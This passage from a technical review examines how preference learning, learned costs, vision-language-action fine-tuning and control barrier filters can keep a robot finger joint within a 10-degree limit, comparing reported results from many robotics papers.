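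The mismatch measure is hard to interpret. The paper counts a mismatch when the recorded and sampled behaviour have different safety labels, and treats it as noise, but the method needs pairs in which the recorded action is safe and the sampled one is unsafe. If mismatches are errors, 62% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah and 38% on Walker2d were still wrong at the end of the measurement. If they are genuine contrasts, the remaining 38% on HalfCheetah and 62% on Walker2d showed no difference in safety. On either reading, at least 38% of the comparisons on each task were wrong or uninformative about safety. The policies may have become safe anyway because the low β gives each comparison little influence.

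### An angle has many causes

The noise is likely to be worse for a joint angle, because no single command determines the angle. Suppose a finger is at 0° and swinging outwards at 100° per second, and the policy can either brake it at 500° per second squared or let it coast. After one command, a thirtieth of a second later, the finger is at 3.1° if it brakes and 3.3° if it coasts. Both angles are safe, and a check at that moment would show almost no difference. After six commands, the finger has come to rest at 10° if it brakes, but has reached its stop at 20° if it coasts.

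The method can also penalize a correct command. Suppose the policy coasts until the finger reaches 5° and then brakes as hard as it can. The finger still swings to 15°, so the recording is unsafe. PREFINE pushes the policy away from every action in the recording. The hard braking, which was the right action by then, initially gets the same push as the coasting that caused the violation.

A command changes a joint's speed sooner than its angle. After one step in the example, the two choices differ in speed by 17° per second, a sixth of the finger's speed, but in angle by less than 3% of the 10° limit. PREFINE's good results on speed limits may therefore not carry over to angle limits. Its results on position limits are mixed. It failed on CarCircle, where the car has to stay inside a boundary, but succeeded on BallCircle and on the two tasks that involve avoiding hazards.

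One remedy is to estimate the long-run cost of each action. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, learn a cost for each step by comparing a few unsafe recordings with a large collection of mixed ones. They then train a second network so that

long-run cost of an action = cost now + γ × long-run cost of what follows

With γ at 0.99, a cost of 1 six steps later adds 0.94 to the long-run cost of the command that led to it. Coasting at 0° would therefore have a high long-run cost well before the finger leaves its range. The policy imitates the mixed recordings while keeping this long-run cost low, and the weight on the cost grows when the policy chooses higher-cost actions than the recordings contain.

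OSIL suits the finger in another way, because it needs no set of purely safe throws, though some of the mixed recordings still have to show safe throwing. On three speed-limit and three navigation tasks in simulation, OSIL's costs came close to those of a method that was given the true rewards and costs. It became less safe as Burnwal and colleagues cut the number of unsafe recordings from 50 to 5. They did not compare it with PREFINE.

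*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) divides the blame differently. Its network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the attempt is still within the limit. If the product is 0.95 before a step and the step's factor is 0.2, the estimate drops to 0.19, and that step gets most of the blame. Steps that are equally common in accepted and rejected attempts tend to keep a factor near 1, which avoids RLSF's problem of copying an unsafe label to every step in a segment. Training then requires at least a chosen share of attempts, 90% in the experiments, to be acceptable. Training also has to collect new attempts as the policy changes, so a physical hand would exceed the limit during some of them.

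A person could also point to the bad part of a trajectory. Holk (2025), in *Improving Sample-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observes that preferring a whole trajectory implicitly approves everything in it, and lets people highlight which parts were good or bad. That would narrow the search for the command at fault, but a technician watching a throw would probably highlight the moment when the finger is visibly bent, a fifth of a second after that command. The program would therefore still need something like OSIL's long-run cost.

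### When the learned reward forgets the task

Fine-tuning can also erase a skill from the reward model before the policy changes. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, studied robots that had learned a task from a reward model and then had to adopt a new style from a few further comparisons. In one simulation, a robot arm had learned to close a drawer, and 200 new comparisons favoured approaching from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the whole reward network to fit these comparisons, and the network then gave high scores only to a small region of states. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side but might push against the table instead of closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

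Comparisons of finger angles could have the same effect. If every new pair shows two equally good throws that differ in finger angle, the new data doesn't indicate that the ball has to arrive. Fitting the network to these pairs can then overwrite the part of the score that concerns the ball without making any of the new predictions worse.

FLoRA freezes the original network and adds a small correction to each hidden layer:

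new weights = original weights + B × A

Here A and B are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the original weights. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With the width of 16 that Marta and colleagues used, A and B together have 8,192. B starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged when training begins. The few new comparisons can also distort only an eighth as many numbers as they could if the whole layer were trained.

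With 400 comparisons on the drawer task, FLoRA kept more of the original reward than ordinary fine-tuning (4,622 against 3,412) and followed the new preference better. With 200 comparisons, FLoRA still kept more of the original reward (3,576 against 2,971) but followed the preference less well (−94 against −18). Results varied a lot between runs. An engineer can give the correction more weight, which improves the style but lowers the original reward.

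Marta and colleagues then tested the trained policies on physical robots. A Franka arm had to close a real drawer slowly. It pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.6 cm with FLoRA and 0.5 mm with ordinary fine-tuning. None of the methods closed the drawer fully, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one. The fine-tuned arm did move fairly slowly, but this was useless because it hardly moved the drawer, just as keeping a finger within 10° would be useless if the hand no longer threw.

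Spot, a four-legged robot, had to follow a person while staying on one side. It reached its goal position in 65% of 20 attempts with FLoRA and 10% with fine-tuning. A third method, which creates extra training data from the comparisons, reached 75% but came close to colliding with the person in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for FLoRA.

These preferences concerned height, side and speed, and none set a joint limit. A program supplied the answers. A small correction seems well suited to a mild change of style, but it might not produce a steep drop in the reward at exactly 10°. Marta and colleagues warn that the approach may be insufficient for large changes to the model.

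For the forefinger, an engineer can avoid reward forgetting by leaving the task reward alone and adding a separate cost, either learned or written. The policy can still lose skill during the adjustment. *PACT* (2026), which adds written safety costs to working manipulation policies, warns that strict enforcement may remove movements the task depends on when safe behaviour differs a lot from the original. For example, if a throw relied on holding the finger wide, the policy would have to learn a different throw.

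## Do these methods carry over to large pretrained robot models?

Most of the policies described so far are small networks that receive the robot's state as a short list of numbers. A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot actions. Its developers train it on large collections of recorded demonstrations, so most operators could not retrain it from scratch just to keep one finger within 10°. A generative motion planner samples a complete movement from a learned distribution, much as an image generator samples a picture.

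Engineers can still adjust both kinds of model with preferences or costs. But the models' action probabilities are awkward to compare, and camera images are often the only evidence of whether an action was safe.

### What replaces the action probability

The direct preference loss requires the probability that the policy assigns to each recorded action. Some vision-language-action models provide this probability because they divide the range of each command into small intervals, called tokens, and predict the next token as a language model predicts the next word. But these probabilities are misleading because they don't reflect that 6° is close to 5° and 18° is not.

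Suppose a technician approved a command of 5°. One policy chooses 5° with 30% probability and 6° with 70%. Another chooses 5° with 30% probability and 18° with 70%, so it usually breaks the limit. Both policies have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of the approved command.

For other models, calculating the probability of a particular action is impractical during training. A *flow-matching* model starts with random numbers and turns them into an action in several steps, with a network predicting how the numbers should change at each step. Diffusion models are similar but usually take more steps. Researchers use the network's error instead of the probability. They mix a recorded movement with noise and measure how accurately the network recovers the original. A small error means that the movement is typical of the model and can stand in for a high probability.

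### Preference pairs computed from geometry

*NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this substitute to reduce collisions in a motion planner for a seven-joint Franka arm. The planner receives a point cloud from depth cameras, the arm's starting position and a goal for the hand. It outputs eight sets of joint angles, the first at the start and the last at the goal, and a smooth curve through them gives the full motion.

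The planner first learned by imitating millions of successful motions. None of these motions included a collision, so this training did not explicitly penalize grazing an obstacle. On the hardest of three test sets, about 41% of the motions the planner sampled hit something.

To correct this, a program sampled several motions for each of many training problems and computed

clearance = smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle during the motion

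The value is negative if the arm enters an obstacle, and falls further as the collision gets deeper. Tian and colleagues paired the motion with the most clearance, as the preferred example, with the one with the least, as the rejected example. They discarded pairs whose clearance differed by less than 1 cm, which left 24,125. The simulator supplied the exact shapes and positions of the obstacles, so nobody had to label anything. Like a state-wise limit, the value depends on the worst moment of the motion, so a brief collision lowers it as much as a long one of the same depth.

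For each pair, training computes

gap = error on the rejected motion − error on the preferred motion

lead = gap for the new planner − gap for the reference planner

and then minimises

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(β × lead)) ] + error on the expert motions

The errors differ only slightly, so β has to be large, and Tian and colleagues set it to 100. Suppose the reference planner has an error of 0.50 on both motions, while the new planner has 0.49 on the preferred one and 0.51 on the rejected one. The lead is 0.02, which gives the preference a predicted probability of 88%. The last term keeps the planner imitating the experts, much like the imitation term in PREFINE.

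| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled motions with no collision | 58.5% | 76.9% |
| Success with a single sample | 62.8% | 76.9% |
| Success when choosing among many samples | 89.6% | 93.6% |
| Success on a real arm | 79.7% | 86.0% |

The first three rows come from the hardest simulated test set, and the last from more than 500 planning problems with physical obstacles. A planner that had imitated a different set of expert motions improved more on the real arm, from 73.8% to 86.8%.

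Tian and colleagues also tested continued training on the expert motions alone, a comparison missing for PREFINE. After this training, 58.6% of samples avoided collisions, almost the same as before, so the gain came from the preference pairs. Still, nearly a quarter of the samples collided after preference tuning. The planner reached 93.6% only by sampling many motions and checking them against the obstacles its cameras detected.

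### The same recipe for a joint angle

The recipe should work for joint angles too, because the distance from each planned angle to its limit is just as easy to compute. This is an inference, not a reported result. Tian and colleagues checked joint limits when they counted successes but ranked motions only by clearance. For the finger, the score could be the margin from the logical formula described earlier, 10° minus the largest angle to either side during the motion. The planner already outputs joint angles, so this calculation needs no cameras or obstacle map.

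A graded score would also help if the planner never kept the finger within its limit. If every sample peaked between 14° and 18°, yes-or-no labels would mark them all unsafe and provide no preference pairs. Ranking by margin would still put the 14° motion first, and repeated rounds of sampling and tuning might bring the finger inside the limit.

The program should compute the margin over the full motion, not just at the eight stored positions. If four equally spaced positions put the joint at 0°, 9°, 9° and 0°, a natural cubic spline (a standard smooth curve) through them peaks at 10.35°, so the motion breaks the limit even though all four positions satisfy it.

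Training would also need to protect the throw itself. Every motion in *NeurRAFT* ends at the goal, so a preference for clearance can't make the arm miss it, but a throw has no such fixed end. If the larger margin is always preferred, training will keep pulling a finger from 6° towards 0°, even if this spoils the throw. An engineer could compare only successful throws and treat all margins above a degree or two as equal. Contact is another difference, because a ball landing on the hand can push the finger beyond its planned angle.

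### Successful but unsafe

Task success is a poor guide to safety in these models. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks and checked each attempt against whichever of eight kinds of safety rule applied. The rules include limits of 200 newtons on contact forces, 5 mm on the movement of bystander objects and 15° on the tilt of a carried object.

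Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90% of tabletop attempts but broke a rule in 18% to 28% of them. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke a rule. Among five kitchen models that started from the same set of positions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe attempts stayed between 49% and 52%. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will put less strain on the hardware.

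None of the eight rules limits a joint angle. The closest is a cap of 87 newton-metres on joint torque, which no model exceeded. That is only mildly reassuring, because 87 is the limit for the arm's first four joints, while the wrist joints have a limit of 12 newton-metres.

A joint-angle rule would probably be easy to add, since the benchmark already records the state of the joints at every step. Fan and colleagues added a different rule in fewer than 100 lines of code, and checking 600 recorded attempts took 1.3 seconds. Their severity score would also suit the finger. It divides the amount by which a signal exceeds its threshold by the distance from the threshold to a "severe" value, and is capped at 1. If the threshold is 10° and the severe value is the stop at 20°, a finger at 12° would score 0.2 and one at 18° would score 0.8.

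Fan and colleagues also used the benchmark's labels to tune π0.5, a vision-language-action model that generates actions by flow matching. It succeeded in 1,577 of 1,600 attempts, but 202 of those successes broke a rule, nearly always by pushing a bystander object too far. A program formed 607 pairs, each with a safe success and an unsafe one from the same starting position. Both attempts in each pair completed the task, so the preference was about safety alone.

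In 200 new attempts, tuning raised the share of safe attempts from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. Imitating a random selection of safe successes gave 86.0% safe attempts, and focusing imitation on the two tasks with the most violations gave 88.0%. The comparisons therefore seem to provide a benefit here that imitation doesn't, although the weakest of the three runs reached only 88.5%. In preliminary runs with a larger β, the model's error rose on both safe and unsafe attempts. This looks like the problem described for PREFINE, in which comparisons can shift probability from both options to unrelated actions.

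### When a person takes over

Unlike a simulator, which can restart repeatedly from the same position, a physical robot cannot go back to the moment before it dropped a part. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) get around this in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* by learning from interventions. An operator watches and takes over with a hand controller when the robot runs into trouble. The program labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the rest, including the operator's corrections, as desirable.

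These labels don't have to come in pairs. Training raises the log-ratio of desirable actions and lowers that of undesirable ones, measuring both against how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. To account for distances between tokens, the program converts the policy's predicted tokens back into a continuous action, measures the error from the recorded action, and sets

weight of a desirable action = 1 − e^(−b × share)

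weight of an undesirable action = e^(−c × share)

where "share" is the action's share of the total error in its training batch, and b and c are constants. Suppose a batch contains two desirable finger commands, both 5°, and the policy's own commands in those situations are 6° and 18°. The errors are 1° and 13°. With b = 1, the weights are about 0.07 and 0.60, so the second example counts nearly nine times as much. An undesirable action gets the most weight when the policy is still close to repeating it. The weights change how strongly each example affects training, but the loss still gives no credit for choosing a neighbouring token.

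In four simulated tasks, the method raised average success from 40.5% to 48%. A similar method without the reweighting reached 43.5%. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a peg, success rose from 65% to 85% over 20 attempts. Xia and colleagues measured only task success and tested the method only on models that use tokens.

An operator could use the method to discourage a strained posture during slow work, but a throw is too fast for this. A finger that swings outwards at 100° per second travels from neutral to its stop in a fifth of a second, about as long as a person takes to react. A program that reads the joint sensor could instead label the violation and the actions that led up to it.

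### Costs judged from images

Engineers can also train a large model on the constrained problem. Zhang and colleagues introduced SafeVLA in 2025, and according to Fan and colleagues, it was one of the first methods to train a vision-language-action model this way. SafeVLA trains a simulated home robot by trial and error, adds up penalties for safety violations, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to weigh the total against the task reward. The hazards include blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

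Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that this penalises cost throughout training, which can make the robot too cautious without ruling out violations. Their method trains for the task where the robot can remain safe and for recovery where it may not. It starts from a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A network called a safety critic then learns

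value of an action = (1 − γ) × margin now + γ × the smaller of (margin now, best value at the next step)

Taking the smaller number makes the value follow the worst margin still to come, instead of a total. Suppose the finger is at 2° and swinging outwards so fast that it needs another 10° to stop, as in the earlier braking example, so it will reach 12° even with full braking. The margin now is 8°, but with γ close to 1 the value is about −2°, because the finger can no longer avoid passing its limit by 2°.

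If the value of the policy's intended action is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it drops the task reward and adjusts the action to raise the value. At 2° in the example, the policy would learn to brake, however accurate the throw might have been. A weight much like a Lagrange multiplier still sets the strength of this correction, but it has no effect in states that the critic rates as safe. The correction applies only during training, and nothing restricts the finished policy when it runs.

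The program estimates the margin from images. A separate vision-language model rates every camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. The program adds up the ratings with hand-set weights, then fits a formula that converts the total into a margin, using one label per attempt that records whether anything unsafe happened.

Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. Success here means reaching the goal without a single violation:

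| Environment | Success: SafeVLA | Success: ShieldVLA | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Small wheeled robot | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Home robot, navigating | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetching | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm, reaching | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

They report that cost fell by 57% on average and success rose by 0.13. The success figure matches their results, but the five cost reductions average 47%, or 55% if one sums the costs before comparing them. The improvement is still substantial, though the arm reached its goal safely in fewer than half of its attempts.

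Much of the gain seems to come from separating the two aims. When Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a penalty in every state, the small wheeled robot's success fell from 0.54 to 0.33 and its cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

The image ratings are less convincing. On difficult frames from before a collision, the best version of the scorer rated an unsafe frame as more dangerous than a safe one about 61% of the time (guessing would score 50%). It would hardly do better at telling a finger at 10° from one at 11°. Forces are even harder to judge from images. Fan and colleagues found that excessive force in tabletop tasks typically lasted a single 50-millisecond step.

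For a joint with a sensor, an engineer could replace the image ratings with the exact margin in degrees and leave the rest of the method unchanged. In the simple car environment, using true distances instead of ratings raised success from 0.32 to 0.38 and lowered the cost from 1.30 to 1.13. The signal should still be graded, however. When Tayal and Nambi used one that showed only whether a collision was happening, the arm's cost fell to 1.20, but its success also fell, from 0.45 to 0.25. That signal didn't show danger approaching, so the critic became too cautious. The finger task's 0-or-1 cost could cause the same problem.

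*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to avoid real collisions while the policy is learning. A video model predicts what the cameras would show after each proposed action. One network estimates task progress from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. Each attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average score near a threshold of 0.2.

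With obstacles close to the target object, the trained policy completed 53.25% of simulated attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were farther away but in the robot's path, an arrangement that neither policy had trained on, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real Franka arms, the policy completed 70% of attempts safely across five tasks. Training on predictions would prevent many joint-limit violations on a real finger, but so would training in an ordinary physics simulator, which calculates the joint angle exactly.

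### The same hand position, a different joint angle

Neither ShieldVLA nor SafeDojo includes joint angles in its costs, and adding a joint-angle cost might not be enough. ShieldVLA's arm policy and SafeDojo both build on OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that outputs changes in the hand's position and orientation and a command for the gripper. A separate controller works out the arm's joint angles, and an arm with seven joints can usually reach the same hand position with its elbow in many places. The same model output can therefore leave a joint well inside its range in one case and past its limit in another.

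Preferences or costs could teach such a model to avoid hand positions that tend to strain a joint. But the controller, not the model, chooses the joint angles for each position, so an engineer would have to build the limit into the controller. This problem doesn't arise for *NeurRAFT*, which plans joint angles, or for a policy that commands the finger joint directly.

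## What keeps the joint inside its limit when the learned preference fails?

Penalties, learned costs and preferences make some movements less likely but not impossible. If the finger must stay within 10° whatever the policy has learned, an engineer can add a program that changes the policy's unsafe commands before they reach the motors. The program needs the joint's angle, its limit and a model of how the joint responds to commands, but no information about how the policy was trained.

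### Outputs that cannot command a violation

Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, give the policy one output between −1 and 1 for each joint. At every step, their program works out which accelerations are safe and sets

acceleration = lowest safe value + (1 + output) / 2 × (highest safe value − lowest safe value)

An output of −1 gives the lowest safe acceleration and an output of 1 gives the highest, so the policy cannot command an unsafe one.

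The hard part is finding the highest safe acceleration, because it has to leave the joint enough room to brake. Suppose the finger is at 2° and swinging outwards at 80° per second, the motor can brake it at 500° per second squared, and the policy issues 30 commands a second. If the finger coasts for one step, it reaches 4.7° and then needs another 6.4° to stop under full braking, so it ends up at 11.1°. To stop at the 10° limit, it has to brake at 188° per second squared or more during this step. The safe range therefore runs from −500 to −188, and even an output of 1 slows the finger down. Kiemel and Kröger's calculation is longer because they also limit how abruptly the acceleration may change. It ensures that at least one safe acceleration exists at every later step.

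They tested the method on a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm that earned reward for moving all its joints as fast as possible. The best policy for this task swings each joint from one position limit to the other. They also trained policies with two kinds of penalty. A hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint broke a position or speed limit, and a soft one reduced the reward gradually once a joint passed half of either limit. Each row of the table covers 1,000 attempts, with 240 decisions a second:

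| Method | Attempts with a violation | Furthest position (limit = 1) | Average speed (best possible = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 0% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Soft penalty | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| Hard penalty | 52.7% | 1.43 | 0.71 |

The task is about as hard as possible for a penalty, because the reward pulls every joint towards its limits. Penalties would probably do better on the finger. But the method's 0% follows from how it calculates commands, so it should hold for other tasks. The 0% applies to the commanded movement, and a real joint follows its commands with some error. Kiemel and Kröger also ran a policy on a real arm to balance a ball on a plate.

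### A speed limit that shrinks with the remaining angle

A *barrier function* is a function of the robot's state that is non-negative inside the safe region. For the finger's outer limit it can be the remaining angle:

h = 10° − angle

The barrier rule says that h may not shrink faster than in proportion to its own size:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant that the engineer picks. Every degree the finger moves outwards takes one degree off h, so the rule amounts to

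speed towards the limit ≤ α × remaining angle

With α = 5 per second, a finger at 8° may move outwards at up to 10° per second, and a finger at 9.5° at up to 2.5° per second. A finger that starts at 8° and always moves as fast as the rule allows has 0.74° left after 0.2 seconds and about 0.01° after one second, but never reaches the limit. If something pushes the finger out to 12°, h is −2° and the rule makes it move back at 10° per second or faster. A second barrier, angle + 10°, applies the same rule at the −10° limit.

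A filter then sends the motor the permitted speed closest to the policy's command. At 8°, it reduces an outward command of 30° per second to 10° per second, but leaves an outward command of 5° per second or an inward command of 40° per second unchanged. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes the same filter, also with a constant of 5, on three joints of a fruit-picking robot. Each barrier involves only one joint, so the robot can calculate each joint's speed separately, which takes almost no computation.

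Barriers can also help with pretrained models that command the hand's position and leave the joint angles to a separate controller. Morton and Pavone (2025), in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, put barriers into the controller that converts hand movements into joint movements. They point out that safety methods often consider only the joints and neglect how a correction changes the hand's movement, which the learned policy is meant to control.

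### Commanding torque instead of speed

Many controllers command torque, which sets a joint's acceleration. The speed rule can't filter such a command directly, because a torque takes time to change the speed. Engineers therefore turn the speed rule into a new barrier,

g = α × remaining angle − outward speed

and require that g, too, shrink no faster than α × g. This works out to

outward acceleration ≤ α² × remaining angle − 2α × outward speed

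With α = 5 and the finger at 8°, the acceleration limit is 50 − 10 × speed. At 5° per second the finger can keep its speed but not increase it, and at 10° per second it must brake at 50° per second squared or more.

The motor must be able to brake as hard as the rule requires. With α = 5, the hardest braking required inside the allowed range is 500° per second squared, when the finger starts from −10° at the highest permitted speed, 100° per second. This is the most the motor in the example can deliver. With α = 10, the rule would permit 200° per second at −10°, and the finger would need 40° to stop when it has only 20°. A higher α lets the finger move faster near its limit, but above a certain value the rule no longer guarantees that the finger will stop in time.

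The controller also has to convert acceleration into torque, which requires a model of the joint's load. If the hand is holding something heavier than the modeled load, the same torque slows the finger less.

### Errors, delays and outside forces

The guarantee assumes that the joint moves at the commanded speed. Suppose the finger's actual speed can exceed the commanded speed by 5° per second. With α = 5, the finger could then drift out to 11°, the angle at which the rule requires enough inward speed to cancel the error. Subtracting 5° per second from the permitted speed keeps the finger within 10°, but the controller can then no longer send it beyond 9°. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a bound on the speed error in this way, taken from the controller's response, along with a fixed margin inside each actuator's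 range. A speed filter can also work on a robot driven by torque, but according to *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026), the low-level controller must make its speed errors decay exponentially, and the safe region must shrink to allow for them.

Delay makes the filter too permissive. If the finger is at 8° and moving at 30° per second, a reading that is 0.1 seconds old shows it at 5°, so the filter allows 25° per second instead of 10°.

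Slow control causes a similar problem because each command stays in force until the next one. With 30 commands a second and α = 60, a finger at 8° could move at 120° per second for a whole step and reach 12°. Keeping α below the number of commands per second prevents this.

The filter also can't correct a sensor that reads 2° too low, so the finger could reach 12°. It can't stop a falling ball from pushing the finger past its 10° limit either. It can only bring the finger back afterwards, if the motor is stronger than the push.

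### When the robot cannot satisfy every limit

Two barriers can require conflicting commands. Suppose the joint-limit barrier requires the finger to brake at 50° per second squared, while an obstacle-avoidance barrier requires it to accelerate outwards at 20° per second squared. A standard filter has to satisfy both, and no command does. Engineers can instead let the filter violate barriers and penalize the violations, but then someone has to choose how large the penalty is, as with a penalty weight.

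*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) ranks the rules instead. It applies them one at a time, from lowest priority to highest, changing the command only as much as each rule requires. If the joint limit ranks higher, the obstacle rule first sets the acceleration to 20, then the joint rule changes it to −50, and the motor receives −50. If the obstacle rule ranks higher, the motor receives 20. The designer can leave some pairs of rules unranked. The network then learns which of the permitted orders to use, or averages the commands that several orders produce.

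The joint-limit test used a simulated arm with two links. The arm had to follow a path with its tip, avoid an obstacle, and keep the angle between its links within a range. The joint limit took priority over avoiding the obstacle. All the policies learned from demonstrations that avoided the obstacle but ignored the joint limit, so they learned movements that broke it. The table covers 100 test runs per method, with noise added to the commands. A negative obstacle margin means the tip entered the obstacle, and the last column gives the average distance from the goal at the end of a run.

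| Method | Worst joint violation | Smallest obstacle margin | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.198 | −12.04 | 0.702 |
| BarrierNet, no rule-breaking allowed | 0.251 | −9.63 | 0.672 |
| BarrierNet, rule-breaking at a price | 0 | −4.07 | 0.410 |
| PoSafeNet, one order | 0 | 0.018 | 0.527 |
| PoSafeNet, averaged orders | 0 | 0.199 | 0.361 |

If the joint violations are in radians, the plain network exceeded its limit by up to 11°. PoSafeNet removed these violations and took 0.10 to 0.17 seconds per run, compared with 1.6 seconds for BarrierNet, an earlier method that applies all the barriers at once.

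However, PoSafeNet also avoided the obstacle in every run, so the results never show it giving up obstacle avoidance to protect the joint. Wong and colleagues designed the task to meet conditions under which their guarantee holds. The experiment is good evidence that the method can satisfy both rules when that is possible, but weak evidence about what it does when it can't satisfy both.

In a driving simulation, none of the cars crashed when collision avoidance ranked above staying in the lane, but 59% crashed when the team reversed the ranking.

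For the arm, Wong and colleagues call a joint-limit violation unacceptable even if preventing it means the tip enters a forbidden region. That may be right if the region contains a cardboard box, but it is wrong if it contains a person, because a collision could injure them, while a bent robot finger only needs repair. As described earlier, KUKA classes its software joint limits as protection for the machine, not people, which suggests that it also ranks human safety above joint limits.

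The finger can't move past its mechanical stop at 20°, so a plan to avoid someone by doing so would fail. Moving past its 10° operating limit is possible but causes some wear. A sensible order of priority would be the stop, people, the 10° limit, and then objects that are cheaper than the hand. The finger could then spread to 18° to avoid pinching someone's hand but not to save a paper cup. The order might differ for a heavy arm if breaking a joint could make it drop its load on somebody. Moving slowly near people would also prevent many of these conflicts, because a slower joint needs less room to stop.

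In PoSafeNet, the designer supplies the ranking, though Wong and colleagues suggest learning it from data in future. People's comparisons could help decide whether protecting a joint matters more than protecting a vase, but the designer should fix the priority of human safety in advance, since some annotators will overlook a person at the edge of the picture.

### Learning on a real arm

A policy that learns by trial and error on hardware will try bad movements, so the limit has to hold from the first attempt. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, achieve this by reshaping the policy's commands near a limit. For a single joint with one limit, a simple version of their formula is

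share of the requested speed = k × remaining angle / √(1 + (k × remaining angle)²)

With k = 1 per degree, the finger moves at 99.5% of the requested speed when it is 10° from its limit, 89% at 2°, 45% at 0.5° and 10% at 0.1°. The policy can request anything, and it learns from what the joint does. Unlike the barrier filter, the formula in this simple case has the drawback of also slowing a finger that is moving away from a nearby limit.

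Liu and colleagues used the method to teach a seven-joint KUKA arm to score goals in air hockey. Fourteen of the 21 constraints were upper and lower joint-angle limits, and the others mainly kept the arm from hitting the table. A policy trained in simulation scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% on the real table, where the puck and the arm moved differently. After about 24 hours and 3,000 attempts of further training on the real arm, it scored in 71%. A conventional motion planner scored in 30%.

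In evaluations on the real arm, the largest constraint violation stayed close to zero. After 500 attempts, the policy was worse at scoring than when it started, but this did not endanger the arm. An operator could use the same approach to avoid straining the finger while collecting new throws for technicians to compare.

The method still depends on a correct model of the arm. In simulation with an accurate model, 0.1% of training attempts broke a constraint, mainly because the policy issued only 50 commands a second and the arm followed them imperfectly. Violations increased when the model overestimated the arm's top speed, because the arm couldn't carry out the commands meant to keep it safe. Underestimating the top speed was generally safer but made the shots slower. Liu and colleagues say that designing constraints that account for motor strength is still an open problem.

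### Letting people choose how cautious the robot is

Once a barrier enforces the limit, preferences can set how early the robot slows down. *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* tested this on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles to a goal. The barrier applied to the robot's distance from the obstacles, not to its joint angles.

The team tuned four numbers: α, an allowance for the legs failing to follow the commanded velocity, and two allowances for errors in the estimated positions of the obstacles. In each round the robot tried three new combinations from a grid of 13,310. A person compared how well they worked and labelled each as safe or unsafe, and the program then avoided combinations it predicted the person would call unsafe. There were 30 rounds in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, or 120 runs in all.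 If the person compared all three runs in every round with one another, they also made 120 comparisons, far fewer than the thousands that learned rewards and costs usually need.

Settings calculated from the worst possible errors kept the simulated robot safe, but it stopped making progress. The settings that the person preferred took it between the obstacles, although the search for them involved some minor safety violations. The physical robot also walked between the obstacles, in the laboratory and outdoors. The team stopped each stage when the person was satisfied. They also tried the final settings on other arrangements of obstacles but give no rate of violations.

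The person's choices changed what the controller could promise. If the only error is that the legs don't follow the commanded velocity exactly, the barrier can fall below zero by at most

error² / (4 × α × allowance)

For an error of size 1, this gives:

| Preferred settings after | α | Allowance for velocity errors | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.14 m |
| Laboratory | 4 | 0.6 | 0.10 m |
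| Outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.50 m |

The last change made the bound five times looser. *POLAR* (2022), which describes the software behind the experiment, goes too far in saying that this kind of tuning preserves safety guarantees. The full guarantee also requires large enough allowances for errors in the obstacle positions. The worst-case calculation put one of these allowances at 0.485, but the search never tried a value above 0.05. The team itself describes the method as relaxing the safety requirements of a controller that is provably safe but too cautious.

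An operator could avoid this problem with the finger by offering people only settings that keep the guarantee. In the torque example, the motor is strong enough for any α up to 5. At 8°, the finger may move outwards at 4° per second with α = 2, compared with 10° per second with α = 5. Technicians could compare throws made with different values and choose the best balance between speed and gentleness, and none of their choices could send the finger past 10°.

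### Boundaries around a policy that nobody retrains

In *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, Chen, Shah and Bobu propose a way to get limits from people and apply them to a fixed, pretrained policy. Each limit is a preference boundary, which consists of a feature, a threshold and a direction. For the finger, these could be the size of the angle, 10° and "below". When a person corrects the robot, a language model suggests five boundaries that might explain the correction, and the person picks the closest. The policy would receive the chosen boundaries as part of its input, and a program would check its planned movement against them.

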